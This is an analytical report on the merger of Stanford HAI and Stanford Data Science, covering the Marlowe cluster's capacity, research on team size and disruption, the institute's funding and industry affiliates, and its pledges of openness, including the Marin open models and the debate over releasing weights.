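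In September 2026 the computer scientist Jure Leskovec's team had its turn on Marlowe, with up to 192 GPUs for a week. The team is building the molecular part of a "virtual cell", an AI model that learns from DNA, RNA and proteins how a cell works. It had a model with 770 million parameters and is aiming for one with 3 to 15 billion, which it plans to release openly. Stanford has not reported how the run went.

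These reservations leave few GPUs for everyone else. During the 30-day PSI-32B run, which took 24 nodes, the other groups had at most 56 GPUs between them on the remaining seven. Stanford HAI's *Scaling Run Completed* describes a shorter case in more detail, when Giesecke's team used up to 192 GPUs for about 64 hours from Friday 10 July to Monday 13 July. The staff told users two days in advance and then emptied the batch queue. Any batch job still running on Friday afternoon went back into the queue until Monday morning, while the preempt queue ran as usual. Medium projects pay extra so that other jobs will not interrupt theirs, but that protection failed here. Interrupting other users for a long weekend is acceptable for work that no other machine on campus could do. A 30-day run each cycle would be harder to defend, since it would take more than a quarter of Marlowe's capacity for one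 team.

### Patient records and the case for merging

Landay argued for the merger partly by citing the need to apply AI at scale to sensitive data. Marlowe provides that scale, but it can be used only with data that Stanford classifies as low or moderate risk, not high risk. Stanford Data Science specifically bars health information protected by the federal privacy law HIPAA, and anything that identifies a person. Researchers are responsible for making sure their data complies.

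High-risk data such as patient records go to two secure platforms, Nero (a research cloud) and Carina. Stanford Research Computing, part of University IT, runs both, so the merger did not bring them into the institute. A team that wants to train a model on identifiable hospital records has the same choice of machines as before May 2026.

Researchers on some projects can get around this by removing names, dates and other identifying details, which may put the data in a lower risk class. Curtis Langlotz's group is using Marlowe to build a model that interprets medical images, based on Stanford's 2 petabytes of radiology data. The first version, for chest X-rays, was trained on 14.7 million samples. In a test with clinicians, its draft reports were as good as or better than those of resident doctors in 55% of cases. The group's profile has no details on how the researchers prepared the scans,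 but under Marlowe's rules they must have removed the patients' identities. This is easier with X-rays than with doctors' notes, which are full of names and personal details, or with school records from a small town.

Preparing such data well takes people who understand both privacy and statistics, and the merger could make them easier to bring together. But nothing in Marlowe's record so far depended on the merger. HAI's professors could already use the machine, because it was open to all faculty from January 2025. That month, Marlowe's own team described it in *Marlowe* (Kapfer, Stine and colleagues, 2025) as a resource for data science, AI and a wide range of other sciences. Yamins's team ran its test and planned its 30-day run while SDS and HAI were still separate.

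### Small on campus, smaller next to industry

Marlowe does only a small part of Stanford's GPU computing. NVIDIA's *Stanford’s DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery* puts the university's total at more than 18 million GPU-hours a year. Marlowe has averaged about 1.6 million, or 9% of that.

NVIDIA, which sells the chips, does not explain how it arrived at the total of 18 million GPU-hours a year, and the figure is hard to reproduce. Stanford would need about 2,050 GPUs running without a break to deliver that many hours, or nearly 2,800 at Marlowe's rate of use. NVIDIA says Sherlock has over 1,000 GPUs and more than 8,000 users. Together with Marlowe, 1,000 GPUs would give at most 11 million hours. The remaining 7 million would have to come from clusters that departments own, which NVIDIA mentions without giving a number, or from Sherlock having far more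 than 1,000 GPUs. Either is possible at a university of this size. Marlowe probably supplies between a tenth and a fifth of Stanford's GPU-hours.

Counting GPU hours also understates Marlowe's computing power, since an hour on an older or smaller GPU counts the same as an hour on an H100. Marlowe's main advantage is that it can use 192 fast GPUs on one problem. Sherlock serves many more people, most of whom need much less computing power at a time.

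Marlowe is tiny by industry standards. Stanford Research Computing calculates that Marlowe's 11.1 petaflops (11.1 thousand trillion operations a second) would have put it 87th on the May 2024 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. That is impressive for a university, but the ranking uses more precise arithmetic than AI training needs, and many companies do not enter their AI clusters. Chip counts are a better guide. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, some 65 times as many as Marlowe has, and the leading companies have since built much larger clusters with newer chips. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that their model had far less data, computing and engineering behind it than the leading commercial systems.

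A few hundred GPUs cannot close that gap, but most research at Stanford does not need them to. They are enough to train specialised models for biology, medicine or finance, and to test ideas that companies have no commercial reason to pursue. Stanford HAI describes Marlowe as giving faculty computing at "scales previously available only to industry", but this is true only of the scales industry used several years ago.

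Marlowe is also ageing. The H100 came out in 2022, and NVIDIA has since released faster chips. Stanford has published prices for Marlowe up to August 2027 but has not announced a successor or an expansion. User charges could not pay for one, because even at full use they would take 46 years to raise another $30 million.

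## Research teams of 20 to 30 people and the money to pay for them

Landay's main plan for the merged institute is what he calls "team science at scale". He told Stanford HAI that he wants teams of 20 to 30 people made up of professors, postdoctoral researchers, graduate students, research engineers, data scientists, program managers and designers. Scholars of team science usually define a team more broadly, as any two or more scientists who pursue a shared goal.

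### How such a team would differ from a normal lab

Landay contrasts these teams with the traditional lab of about five people. In a lab that size, one professor raises the money and chooses the questions, while a few students and postdocs collect the data, write the code, run the experiments and draft the papers. When a student graduates, the lab loses much of its knowledge of how the code works.

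A team of 25 can divide this work. Engineers build the software and keep it running for years, data scientists prepare the records and check which conclusions the records support, and designers study the people who will use the result. The program manager keeps everyone on schedule, a job that hardly exists in a group of five.

Landay cited health care, cosmology and education in arguing for the merger, but these fields don't all need such teams equally. Astronomers already work in large teams. *Science Policy Research Report* (Cummings, 2018), a review of research on team size, lists the Planck space observatory, the Large Hadron Collider and the ENCODE genomics project as efforts with hundreds or thousands of members. No single lab could have afforded them. Training a large model on hospital data is similar because it takes expensive computing and several kinds of expertise.

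The case for large teams is weaker in education. The education researcher Dora Demszky and colleagues used one of HAI's small seed grants and a partnership grant to build Coteach.ai, which adapts middle-school mathematics lessons to individual students. It won a competition with 1,900 entries and received $400,000 from the Gates Foundation. The group apparently invented it without a team of 25, though running such a tool in thousands of schools might well take that many people.

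### From an essay to a request to the White House

HAI's leaders made this argument before the merger. In October 2025, its three co-directors and Chris Manning published an HAI essay, *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good*. They wrote that universities lacked the computing, the data and the right balance of researchers and software engineers to train people for large AI projects. As evidence, they cited reports that Meta had offered top AI researchers signing packages of around $100 million. They proposed a network of university research centers on several continents that would share leadership, data, computing, models and professional staff. Students would learn by working in the centers' large teams.

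The reported Meta offers show that experts are scarce. They are weaker evidence that universities need bigger teams, because companies were bidding for a few individuals.

The proposal became more specific and more focused on the United States in Stanford HAI (2025), a reply of 26 December 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ideas on speeding up American science. Eight people from HAI and SDS signed it, and Imbens was the only one who signed with an SDS title. The signatories pointed out that industry had produced 90% of the most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, and warned that commercial value would increasingly decide which AI research gets done. They asked the government to support team science through a consortium of universities, companies and government. Its members would share data, computing, staff and openly available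 foundation models, and work together in dedicated labs.

The signatories used national laboratories, including Stanford's SLAC, as one of their models. A national laboratory has permanent engineers, large shared machines and a federal budget that pays for both. Physicists travel to SLAC because few other places have comparable machines, but AI researchers can rent GPUs from many companies, so a national AI lab would have to attract them mainly with its engineers and data.

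The submission also backed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that gives academic researchers computing and data. HAI was among the first to call for a national research cloud of this kind. The signatories wanted Congress to write NAIRR into law and fund it fully, but they considered it only a first step. They did not say how big the new teams should be, what the consortium would cost or which agency should pay for it.

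### Do bigger teams do better research?

The submission cites *The Science of Team Science* (Hall, Vogel and colleagues, 2018) for its definition of team science. The paper reviews 109 studies, most of them based on existing data such as publication records. Its findings generally support collaboration. Larger teams often published more and received more citations, and teams that crossed disciplines or institutions also tended to do better.

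The evidence for teams of 25 is much weaker. The gains in output shrank once teams passed a certain size. Research on teams outside science suggests an ideal of six to nine members, although Hall and colleagues found that in science the best number depends on the field and the question. Teams with a moderate mix of disciplines produced the most cited work, while too much variety could split a team. One study they reviewed suggests a risk for the proposed consortium, because citations fell when the number of institutions in a project rose but the number of authors did not.

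Such studies also can't show whether size itself makes the difference. Cummings found no randomised trials of team size in science. Most large studies treat the people listed as authors on a published paper as the team, so they leave out every team that failed to publish. The author list can also be misleading, since members join and leave during a project. In one of Cummings's hypothetical cases, nine people work on a project, but the resulting paper lists five authors.

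According to Cummings, large studies mostly find that bigger teams produce more papers, patents and citations, while small studies mostly find that bigger teams coordinate worse. Hardly any of this research covers teams as large as Landay's. About 95% of papers in science and engineering have ten or fewer authors, and Cummings's review excludes groups of more than 15.

### The dispute over small teams and disruption

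Publishing more is not the same as changing a field. The best-known evidence for small teams is a 2019 paper in the journal *Nature* by Wu, Wang and Evans, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. To measure whether a paper displaced earlier work or built on it, they used an existing measure called the disruption index:

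D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite it and its references, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4, which counts as moderately disruptive.

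An earlier draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reported that the disruptiveness of papers fell by 70% as teams grew from one to 50 members. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. About two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so differences between the people who choose small and large teams don't fully explain it.

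Wu and colleagues did not conclude that large teams do worse science. They count a paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, which earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel prize, as "developing" work because it confirmed an existing prediction. They also found consistent exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that the study's journal data did not cover. These exceptions matter for Stanford because AI is one of those fields.

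In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans, one of the three researchers, advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely separate projects. This is nearly the opposite of a consortium with shared labs. But small grants may not be enough. In the 2017 draft, small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because reviewers prefer safe proposals.

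Later researchers questioned the index itself. Petersen and colleagues (2024) adjusted for the number of references and citations and reported that larger teams were slightly more disruptive, but they counted only citations from a paper's first five years. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result, but when they counted citations over ten years or more, small teams again had the advantage. They argued that small teams' work takes longer to attract attention.

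The newest study, Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), reverses the finding again. It examined 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references, which automatically lowers their papers' scores. If the new paper in the example above had a longer reference list, two of the six papers that cited only the new paper might also cite one of the added references, and ten further papers might cite only the added references. The score would then drop to (4 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0, although the discovery is the same.

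To remove this bias, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those in single-author papers. Larger teams then scored higher, whether the researchers counted citations over two years or thirty. This answers the objection about slow recognition and is good evidence that the original result came largely from how the index works.

Huang and Xie also designed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was much better than the old one at identifying prize-winning papers, but its scores depend partly on how often a paper is cited. For example, if 200 other papers cite a reference and 5% of the papers citing the new work also cite that reference, the new work scores 0.75 against it with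 1,000 citations but only 0.08 with 20. Larger teams attract more citations on average, so part of their advantage may be popularity.

Huang and Xie do not claim that adding people makes a team more disruptive. Better funding or a different choice of topics could explain the pattern. They also put all papers with ten or more authors in one group, so their result cannot distinguish a team of 25 from a team of ten. The evidence gives Landay less reason to worry that large teams are unoriginal, but it does not show that 25 is a good size. His team would also include managers and designers who might never be listed as authors.

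### Credit, promotion and careers

Working in a large team can hurt a researcher's career, even if the team does good research. Departments promote professors largely for their own discoveries, and doctoral students need a thesis that examiners can recognise as their own work. Individual contributions are hard to judge from a paper with 25 names. A young professor who spends three years building a dataset for everyone else may have little to show a tenure committee.

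The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a report by the body that advises the US government on science, lists changes to promotion and tenure rules, also recommended in 2015, among the measures that could help. Scientists also complained to the National Academies about the bureaucracy of sending money or data to collaborators. A single institute could reduce some of that bureaucracy inside Stanford, but it can't change the promotion rules because its professors belong to departments. The National Academies warn that what works depends on a team's size and complexity, so advice based on ordinary labs may not suit a group of 25.

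The engineers usually have no route to tenure and often depend on grants, so a one-year grant may mean a one-year job. Companies can offer more money and security. The submission's signatories argued that large teams would give talented people a reason to stay in universities. The chance to work on a big public project would probably appeal to some, but the signatories did not address pay or job security.

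The institute could employ engineers permanently and lend them to teams, as it already does on a small scale with Marlowe's research data scientists. It would keep their knowledge when a project ends, but it would have to pay their salaries even in years when donations fall.

### HAI's income and spending

In its last annual report before the merger, Stanford HAI published these accounts for the 2025 fiscal year. They cover HAI alone, not SDS:

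| | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Income** | **$36.2 million** | |
| Gifts and other income | $30.3 million | 83.5% |
| Endowment payouts | $4.6 million | 12.5% |
| Sponsored research | $1.4 million | 4% |
| **Spending** | **$34.5 million** | |
| Research | $12.6 million | 36.5% |
| Operations | $10.5 million | 30.5% |
| Community and programs | $7.9 million | 23% |
| Faculty fellows and research scholars | $3.5 million | 10% |

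HAI therefore depended heavily on gifts. The largest item of income combines gifts with "other income", so the accounts do not show how much came from companies. The endowment is steadier, but its payout covered only about an eighth of spending. Sponsored research, which includes federal grants, brought in very little. Stanford's AI researchers may still receive federal money, since professors normally hold such grants through their own departments.

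HAI has published three grant totals that measure different things. The largest, more than $60 million, covers all the years since HAI's founding. According to Stanford HAI's *Grant Programs*, this money supported 600 projects and more than 415 faculty members, an average of about $100,000 per project.

The second total, $12.8 million, is what Stanford researchers received from HAI in one year. It is slightly more than the research figure in the accounts, so it presumably includes money from another category, such as fellowships. The third, $5.7 million, covers only the named grant programs in that year: $3 million in Hoffman-Yee grants, $2.3 million in seed grants and $0.4 million in cloud computing credits. HAI does not explain the gap of about $7 million between these two totals. Some of it probably went to the more than 50 projects that HAI funded through its industry affiliate program.

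Most of these grants were far too small for a team of 25. In January 2025, for example, Stanford HAI (2025) announced seed grants worth $2.37 million for 32 teams, an average of about $74,000 per team. That can support one or two students for a year, which suits an untested idea.

### What a team of 25 would cost

The Hoffman-Yee grants are the largest of the named programs and the closest to what Landay describes. The seven grants announced on 16 November 2026 total $3.5 million, an average of $500,000 per team for the first year, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*.

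The institute keeps 8% of each grant as an infrastructure charge, under the terms in Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*. That leaves:

$500,000 × 0.92 = $460,000 per team, or $18,400 for each of 25 people

Employing an engineer for a year costs more than $18,400. Cummings's review compares funding one team of 15 for $1.5 million with funding three teams of five for $500,000 each, which gives a rough price of $100,000 per scientist. At that rate, a team of 25 would cost $2.5 million a year, and a Hoffman-Yee grant would pay for four or five people, about the size of the traditional lab that Landay wants to move beyond.

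Cummings chose $100,000 in 2018 for a hypothetical example, and it is almost certainly too low for Silicon Valley in 2026. If the average cost were $150,000 including benefits, the team would need $3.75 million a year, more than this year's seven grants combined. The institute would not have to pay everyone, though, because professors already draw salaries from their schools and some students bring fellowships. If ten of the 25 had other funding, the remaining 15 would still cost $1.5 million at the lower rate, three times the grant.

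After the first year, successful teams present their work at a public symposium and compete for up to $2 million more over the next two years. Their chances are good, since five of the 2024 teams won this second award, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025* (2025). But even the maximum of $2.5 million over three years would pay 25 people for less than a year after the infrastructure charge, assuming the charge also applies to the later money.

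The rules also let a team use the money to pay faculty, graduate students and other research staff, which should include research engineers, but not general or administrative staff, consultants or contractors. A team might therefore have to find another way to pay its program manager.

Applicants had to submit full proposals by 28 April 2026, six days before Stanford announced the merger, so this round doesn't show how the merged institute will spend its money. Stanford HAI (2022) awarded $2.75 million to six teams, an average of about $458,000 each, so first-year grants have grown by only 9% in four years, before inflation. The next call for proposals will be a better sign of whether Landay is moving money towards larger teams.

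### Who would pay the rest

Landay could concentrate the money the institute already has. HAI's whole research budget for 2025 would have paid for about five teams of 25 at the lower rate. One such team costs slightly more than the seed grants that went to 32 teams in January 2025 combined, so Evans's argument about many small bets applies here. The institute would also lose some of its reach across the seven schools, one of its main achievements.

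Donors are the most obvious source of new money, since they probably already provide most of the income. A permanent team needs a permanent source of income, such as an endowment. If the endowment pays out about 5% a year, a common rate at universities, supporting one team of 25 would take a gift of $50 million.

Companies could also pay for some teams. Google DeepMind funds the institute's new AI and Organizations Lab, according to Stanford HAI's *Researchers Worldwide Compete to Shape the Future of AI in Organizations* (2026). But companies are less likely to pay for research with no commercial use, which the submission's signatories most wanted to protect.

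That leaves the federal government, which the signatories wanted as a partner in the consortium. The White House received more than 12,000 comments in response to its request. *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on 29 January that the science office had not published them or answered a question about its next steps. The office had promised only that the comments would inform federal policy.

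The American Council on Education and other university associations responded with a more basic complaint, that uncertain funding and delayed payments for research projects had led some scientists to move their work abroad. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty*, Vanessa Parli, then HAI's director of research, also said many researchers were losing the resources they needed to test new ideas. If federal grants keep shrinking, professors will want the institute's money to keep their existing labs open, which will make it harder to save up for a few large teams.

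More money for NAIRR would help with only part of the cost. The program offers computing and data, and Stanford already has some of both. A team of 25 would still need funding for its engineers' salaries.

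## The promise of openness and the institute's ties to industry

Landay wants the merged institute to do its research in public, whoever pays for it. He told Stanford HAI that all of its work "has to happen openly", with open science, code, data, models and courses. The announcement in Stanford Report calls openness the institute's defining commitment but leaves models off its list of what will be open. Stanford has not explained the difference, which matters because a large model is often the most expensive thing an AI team produces, and nobody can take it back after release.

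The pledge is a nonbinding aim. Neither text sets a deadline or a penalty, and no published condition appears to require grant winners or Marlowe users to release their code, data or models. The institute could easily add such a requirement, since it already sets terms for its grants and for the use of Marlowe. Until it does, professors decide how much to release beyond what journals and outside funders require.

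In an October 2025 essay for Stanford HAI, the institute's leaders complained that AI companies were becoming less open. Meta had announced drastic cuts to its research unit FAIR, and Google DeepMind had introduced six-month embargoes on papers. The leaders argued that modern AI grew out of shared work such as ImageNet, the labelled image collection that Li helped create, and that universities could keep sharing because they don't answer to shareholders. The institute does take money from companies, though, so the terms of that funding also matter.

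### What outsiders can check

Developers use "open" to mean very different things. Many companies that call a model open release only its weights, the trained values of its parameters.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately, adapt it and study its inner workings | Knowledge of what the model learned from |
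| Training data | Search for personal details, copyrighted work or leaked test questions | The exact steps from the data to the model |
| Training code | Look for errors and reuse the method | The data, and usually enough computing to repeat the training |

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on a medical exam. Anyone with the weights can confirm the score. Someone with the training data can also search it for the exam, and might find that 60 of the questions were in it with their answers, which would be hard to tell from the weights alone. If the model got all 60 right, it answered only 20 of the other 40 correctly, so its score on new questions is 50%.

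### What HAI and SDS had already done

HAI's best-known work on openness comes from Percy Liang's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The center's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) runs many models through the same tests and publishes the results on leaderboards, so developers can't choose only the tests on which their models do well. In 2024–25 the center extended HELM beyond text, testing 48 vision-language models on 35 datasets and 17 audio models on 20 datasets, according to Stanford HAI.

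Besides HELM, which measures what a model can do, the center publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models. Researchers have scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Companies may have become more secretive, but the drop overstates the change because the researchers also made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney.

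SDS approached openness as a matter of scientific method. Its Center for Open and Reproducible Science (CORES) aims to let researchers repeat each other's analyses and get the same answer, which requires the original data and code. The center held its sixth annual symposium, on AI and reproducibility, on 29 April 2026, five days before Stanford announced the merger. *What Does AI Mean for Reproducible Science?* (Itoi, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, from fields as different as political science and astrophysics. Landay and the center's director, Russ Poldrack, gave the opening remarks, according to the agenda in Stanford Data Science's *CORES Symposium 2026* (2026).

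Several speakers presented AI as a way to check research. Yiqing Xu described a workflow that uses AI to replicate and reanalyse studies on a large scale, and Steffen Bollman described AI coding agents that automate brain image analysis. Ludwig Schmidt, one of the four junior professors SDS helped recruit, also gave a keynote (Stanford University, *Symposium examines what AI means for reproducible science*, 2026). Such tools could make checking much easier, but they work best on papers with public data and code. AI also makes some research harder to repeat. If a study relies on a company's chatbot and the company later changes or withdraws it, nobody can run the same analysis again.

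### Marin, an AI lab in public

Marin is the most thorough example of what the pledge could mean. Liang and the engineer David Hall started it at Stanford in 2024 to train foundation models openly. In *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) call it an "open lab" that shares its code, data, experiments and training logs as well as the finished model.

The first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). The second, with 32 billion, had its error rate spike during training, and the team had to change the design partway through. Marin published a retrospective on what had failed and why. Such accounts can save other teams from repeating expensive mistakes, but companies rarely publish them.

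Marin then outgrew its resources at Stanford. It had one full-time worker and borrowed computers, and Hall wrote that the project had more or less exhausted what it could do with them. In the summer of 2025 it joined Open Athena, a nonprofit, and its full-time staff has since grown to ten. HAI's last annual report still presents Marin as one of the center's three large initiatives. But Stanford did not supply the staff and computers Marin needed to grow, which is a warning for Landay's plan to build large teams inside the university.

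The newest model has 535 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters (here 23 billion) for each token, so it takes far less computation to train and run than its size suggests.

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team began by collecting 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens and removing 2.33 billion duplicate documents. The team also deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, so that the model could not memorise the answers. It sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then trained about 1,000 small models on different mixtures to estimate which would work best. The list of sources, the processing code and the records of the small runs are public, so outsiders can test the benchmark filter. It probably missed some leaked questions,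 because an exact match doesn't catch rewording.

Before the main run, the team publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The public could then follow the training live. A public forecast stops a team from adjusting its expectations to fit the result and tests whether the team understands its own method. Two earlier Marin models had finished within 1% of their targets.

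Training ended on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks early, after 18 trillion tokens. Dial, the engineer who led the design, explains his choices in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) and lists faults the team found in preparation. In one run out of ten, a calculation split across several chips went wrong about once in 10,000 steps and damaged part of the model. Dial also admits that he favoured designs the team had already tried, because the team had to finish by December.

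The run took roughly 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or 2.5 × 10²⁴, operations. Marlowe would have needed about 11 months to do this with 192 GPUs at the speed of its one-day test in February. Marin instead used 768 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, with a gift from the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori.

This model has finished only pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. It still needs post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The latest Marin model to complete both is Snowball, which came out on 29 October and has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) links to a public map of more than 100 experimental versions, 14 of which led to the released model. Readers can trace the data, code and decisions behind each version. Most versions got worse on at least some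 tests, a detail that a normal product launch would leave out.

The team estimates that Snowball is about as good as OpenAI's GPT-OSS but nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Its average rank across the tests was 8.13, compared with 8.93 for GPT-OSS (lower is better), but a difference of less than 4.14 could be due to chance. Larger open models are further ahead. In October, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranked Meta's Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open-weight model, but still behind the best Chinese ones. Companies rarely publish the full training data for such models, however, so outsiders can check much less about them than about Snowball.

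Openness has been slower to attract outside help. Researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena first made substantial contributions to a Marin model with Snowball, about two years after the project began. One, at UC Berkeley, made the model better at using a computer's command line, and another, at a German supercomputing center, trained it to correct its mistakes.

### Does safety require openness?

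Landay argues that openness is necessary for safety as well as for science. He told Stanford HAI that people can't judge whether AI systems are safe or harmful "if you don't know what's in them". He did not explain why, but his reasoning probably starts from the limits of testing. Testers can try only a tiny share of the requests that users will make, and the model's behaviour on the rest depends on its training data and what its developer rewarded. Outsiders who know neither have to trust the developer, which has a commercial interest in the model being judged safe.

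Knowing the training data helps more in showing that a system is safe than in showing that it is harmful. One dangerous answer can prove harm, and a tester can find it without knowing anything about the training. To show that a system is safe, testers have to rule out dangerous answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Knowing the data helps with this but is not enough, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its data and weights. Even Marin's engineers, who had access to everything, found some faults only by running the system for a long time.

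HAI's HELM is good evidence against the strongest version of Landay's claim, since the center uses it to compare the safety of closed models from outside. Companies can also give government testers deeper access in private. However, a tester without the training data can't rule out that a model has memorised the test, and the public learns little from private checks. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency does. These are good reasons to publish more about data and test results, but they don't show that developers must also release the weights.

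Releasing weights is dangerous because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. Liang and other researchers at his center have replied that critics should measure the "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and search engines. By that standard Snowball adds very little, because better open models are already available. This defence gets weaker as open projects approach the frontier, which is Marin's goal.

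Scholars from HAI and two of its centers advised the White House in March 2025 to promote open innovation. Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) presents open innovation as an advantage for American competitiveness, which doesn't resolve concerns about misuse. Stanford's statements about the merger include no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

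Patient data are a stricter limit on the promised openness, because Landay plans to use sensitive data and researchers can't publish identifiable medical records. A model trained on those records may reproduce parts of them, so releasing its weights can also expose patients. Researchers can publish their code, summarize their patient data and let approved colleagues use the data under an agreement. Stanford researchers already share CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays with the patients' identities removed. Such sharing lets other specialists check the work, but it is less open than Landay's list suggests, and Stanford has not said when exceptions will apply.

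### What companies pay and what they get

HAI secured $22 million through its industry programs in 2024–25, according to its annual report. Some of that was probably for later years, since the largest members sign up for three years at a time. If all of it had arrived that year, it would have been about three-fifths of HAI's income.

The merged institute has kept HAI's industry affiliate program. Stanford HAI's *Industry* gives the current terms for three levels of membership, and Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* gives those for the most expensive:

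| Level | Yearly fee | Research money the company can direct | Share of fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | $5 million | $1,155,000 | 23% |
| Strategic | $1 million | $550,000 | 55% |
| Impact | $350,000 | $200,000 | 57% |
| Ecosystem | $75,000 | None | 0% |

The institute uses the term "wallet" for the money a company can direct. Strategic members can spend it on projects with particular professors, sending a visiting scholar, or a program in which a company expert mentors a doctoral student under a professor's supervision. Impact members support broader research themes. Companies at all three of these levels get invitations to conferences and breakfasts, and can nominate speakers.

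HAI has priced project funding in "research tokens" of $85,000, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program* (2022), and Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates* quotes the same price. One token is worth slightly more than HAI's average seed grant in January 2025, so a Strategic member can pay for about six projects of that size. A founding member directs a smaller share of its fee, but the share has grown. Under the older terms in Stanford HAI's *Founding Members Program*, it directed $800,000 of the same $5 million fee. Each founding member also pays the equivalent of 14% of HAI's 2025 income, so losing one would noticeably reduce the institute's income.

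The companies come from finance, health, consulting and technology. The brochure for founding members includes endorsements from executives at Google, IBM and Wells Fargo. Accenture is an affiliate, and HAI has taught courses for Accenture's clients in Abu Dhabi and Singapore. IBM and the venture capital firm Felicis joined a separate program on making AI models more efficient. The Stanford AI Lab charges $250,000 a year for its own program and lists two members, UST Global and Evernorth. Membership at the Center for AI Safety, another of HAI's centers, starts at $50,000, according to Stanford University's *Industry Affiliates Program*. Amazon is funding fellowships for ten doctoral students, according to Stanford University's data science news.

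HAI's affiliate program funded more than 50 new projects for more than 40 faculty members in 2024–25. At one token ($85,000) each, 50 projects would cost $4.25 million. That would account for more than half of the $7 million that HAI gave researchers that year outside its named grant programs.

Many of these projects were in areas that matter to the members' businesses, such as financial technology, insurance, marketing and user interface design. Markus Pelger, for example, studied statistical arbitrage, a way of profiting from small mispricings in financial markets. Other supported projects had broader uses. Mykel Kochenderfer developed a framework for governing AI responsibly in decentralised organisations, and Diyi Yang built a system for testing how well people and AI agents work together.

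The institute promises to share the results of company visits with all members and the public, and says it will use and develop open-source software. But it states only an "intention" to make its software open source, and this covers only software that it decides to release. Strategic members also get "early visibility into results", which can give them a head start.

### Rules on publication and outside interests

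Stanford's rules protect professors' freedom to publish. Its policy on openness in research bars secret research, and Stanford HAI's *Corporate Affiliate Program* promises to follow it. Sponsors can normally ask only for a short delay in publication, for example to apply for a patent. A member that pays extra can name the professor or research area it wants to support, but the program's director decides how to use the money and the results must be open. According to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies*, each affiliate program must keep an up-to-date public website. Some programs at Stanford give their highest-paying members access to governance boards. The merged institute's published benefits for its Strategic, Impact and Ecosystem members don't include such access.

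Such rules do less to stop companies from influencing which questions professors study. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made a well-known version of this criticism in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science faculty at four universities, including Stanford, and found that most of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This does not prove that the money changed anyone's findings, but companies can influence research without suppressing papers if professors choose topics they know attract funding.

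HAI responded by publishing statements on its independence, values and fundraising policy. The statements are hard to check because HAI's accounts don't show how much each company gave.

The Transparency Index offers a more practical test, since Liang's center uses it to grade companies that also fund research at Stanford. IBM, which belongs to an HAI program, came first in 2025 with 95 out of 100. The indicators and the data behind the scores are public, so anyone can check them for favouritism. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) also discloses that Kevin Klyman began a job at Google, one of the graded companies, in October 2025. The team had finished the scores by then, and a co-author reviewed Klyman's contributions, though an outside reviewer would have been more convincing.

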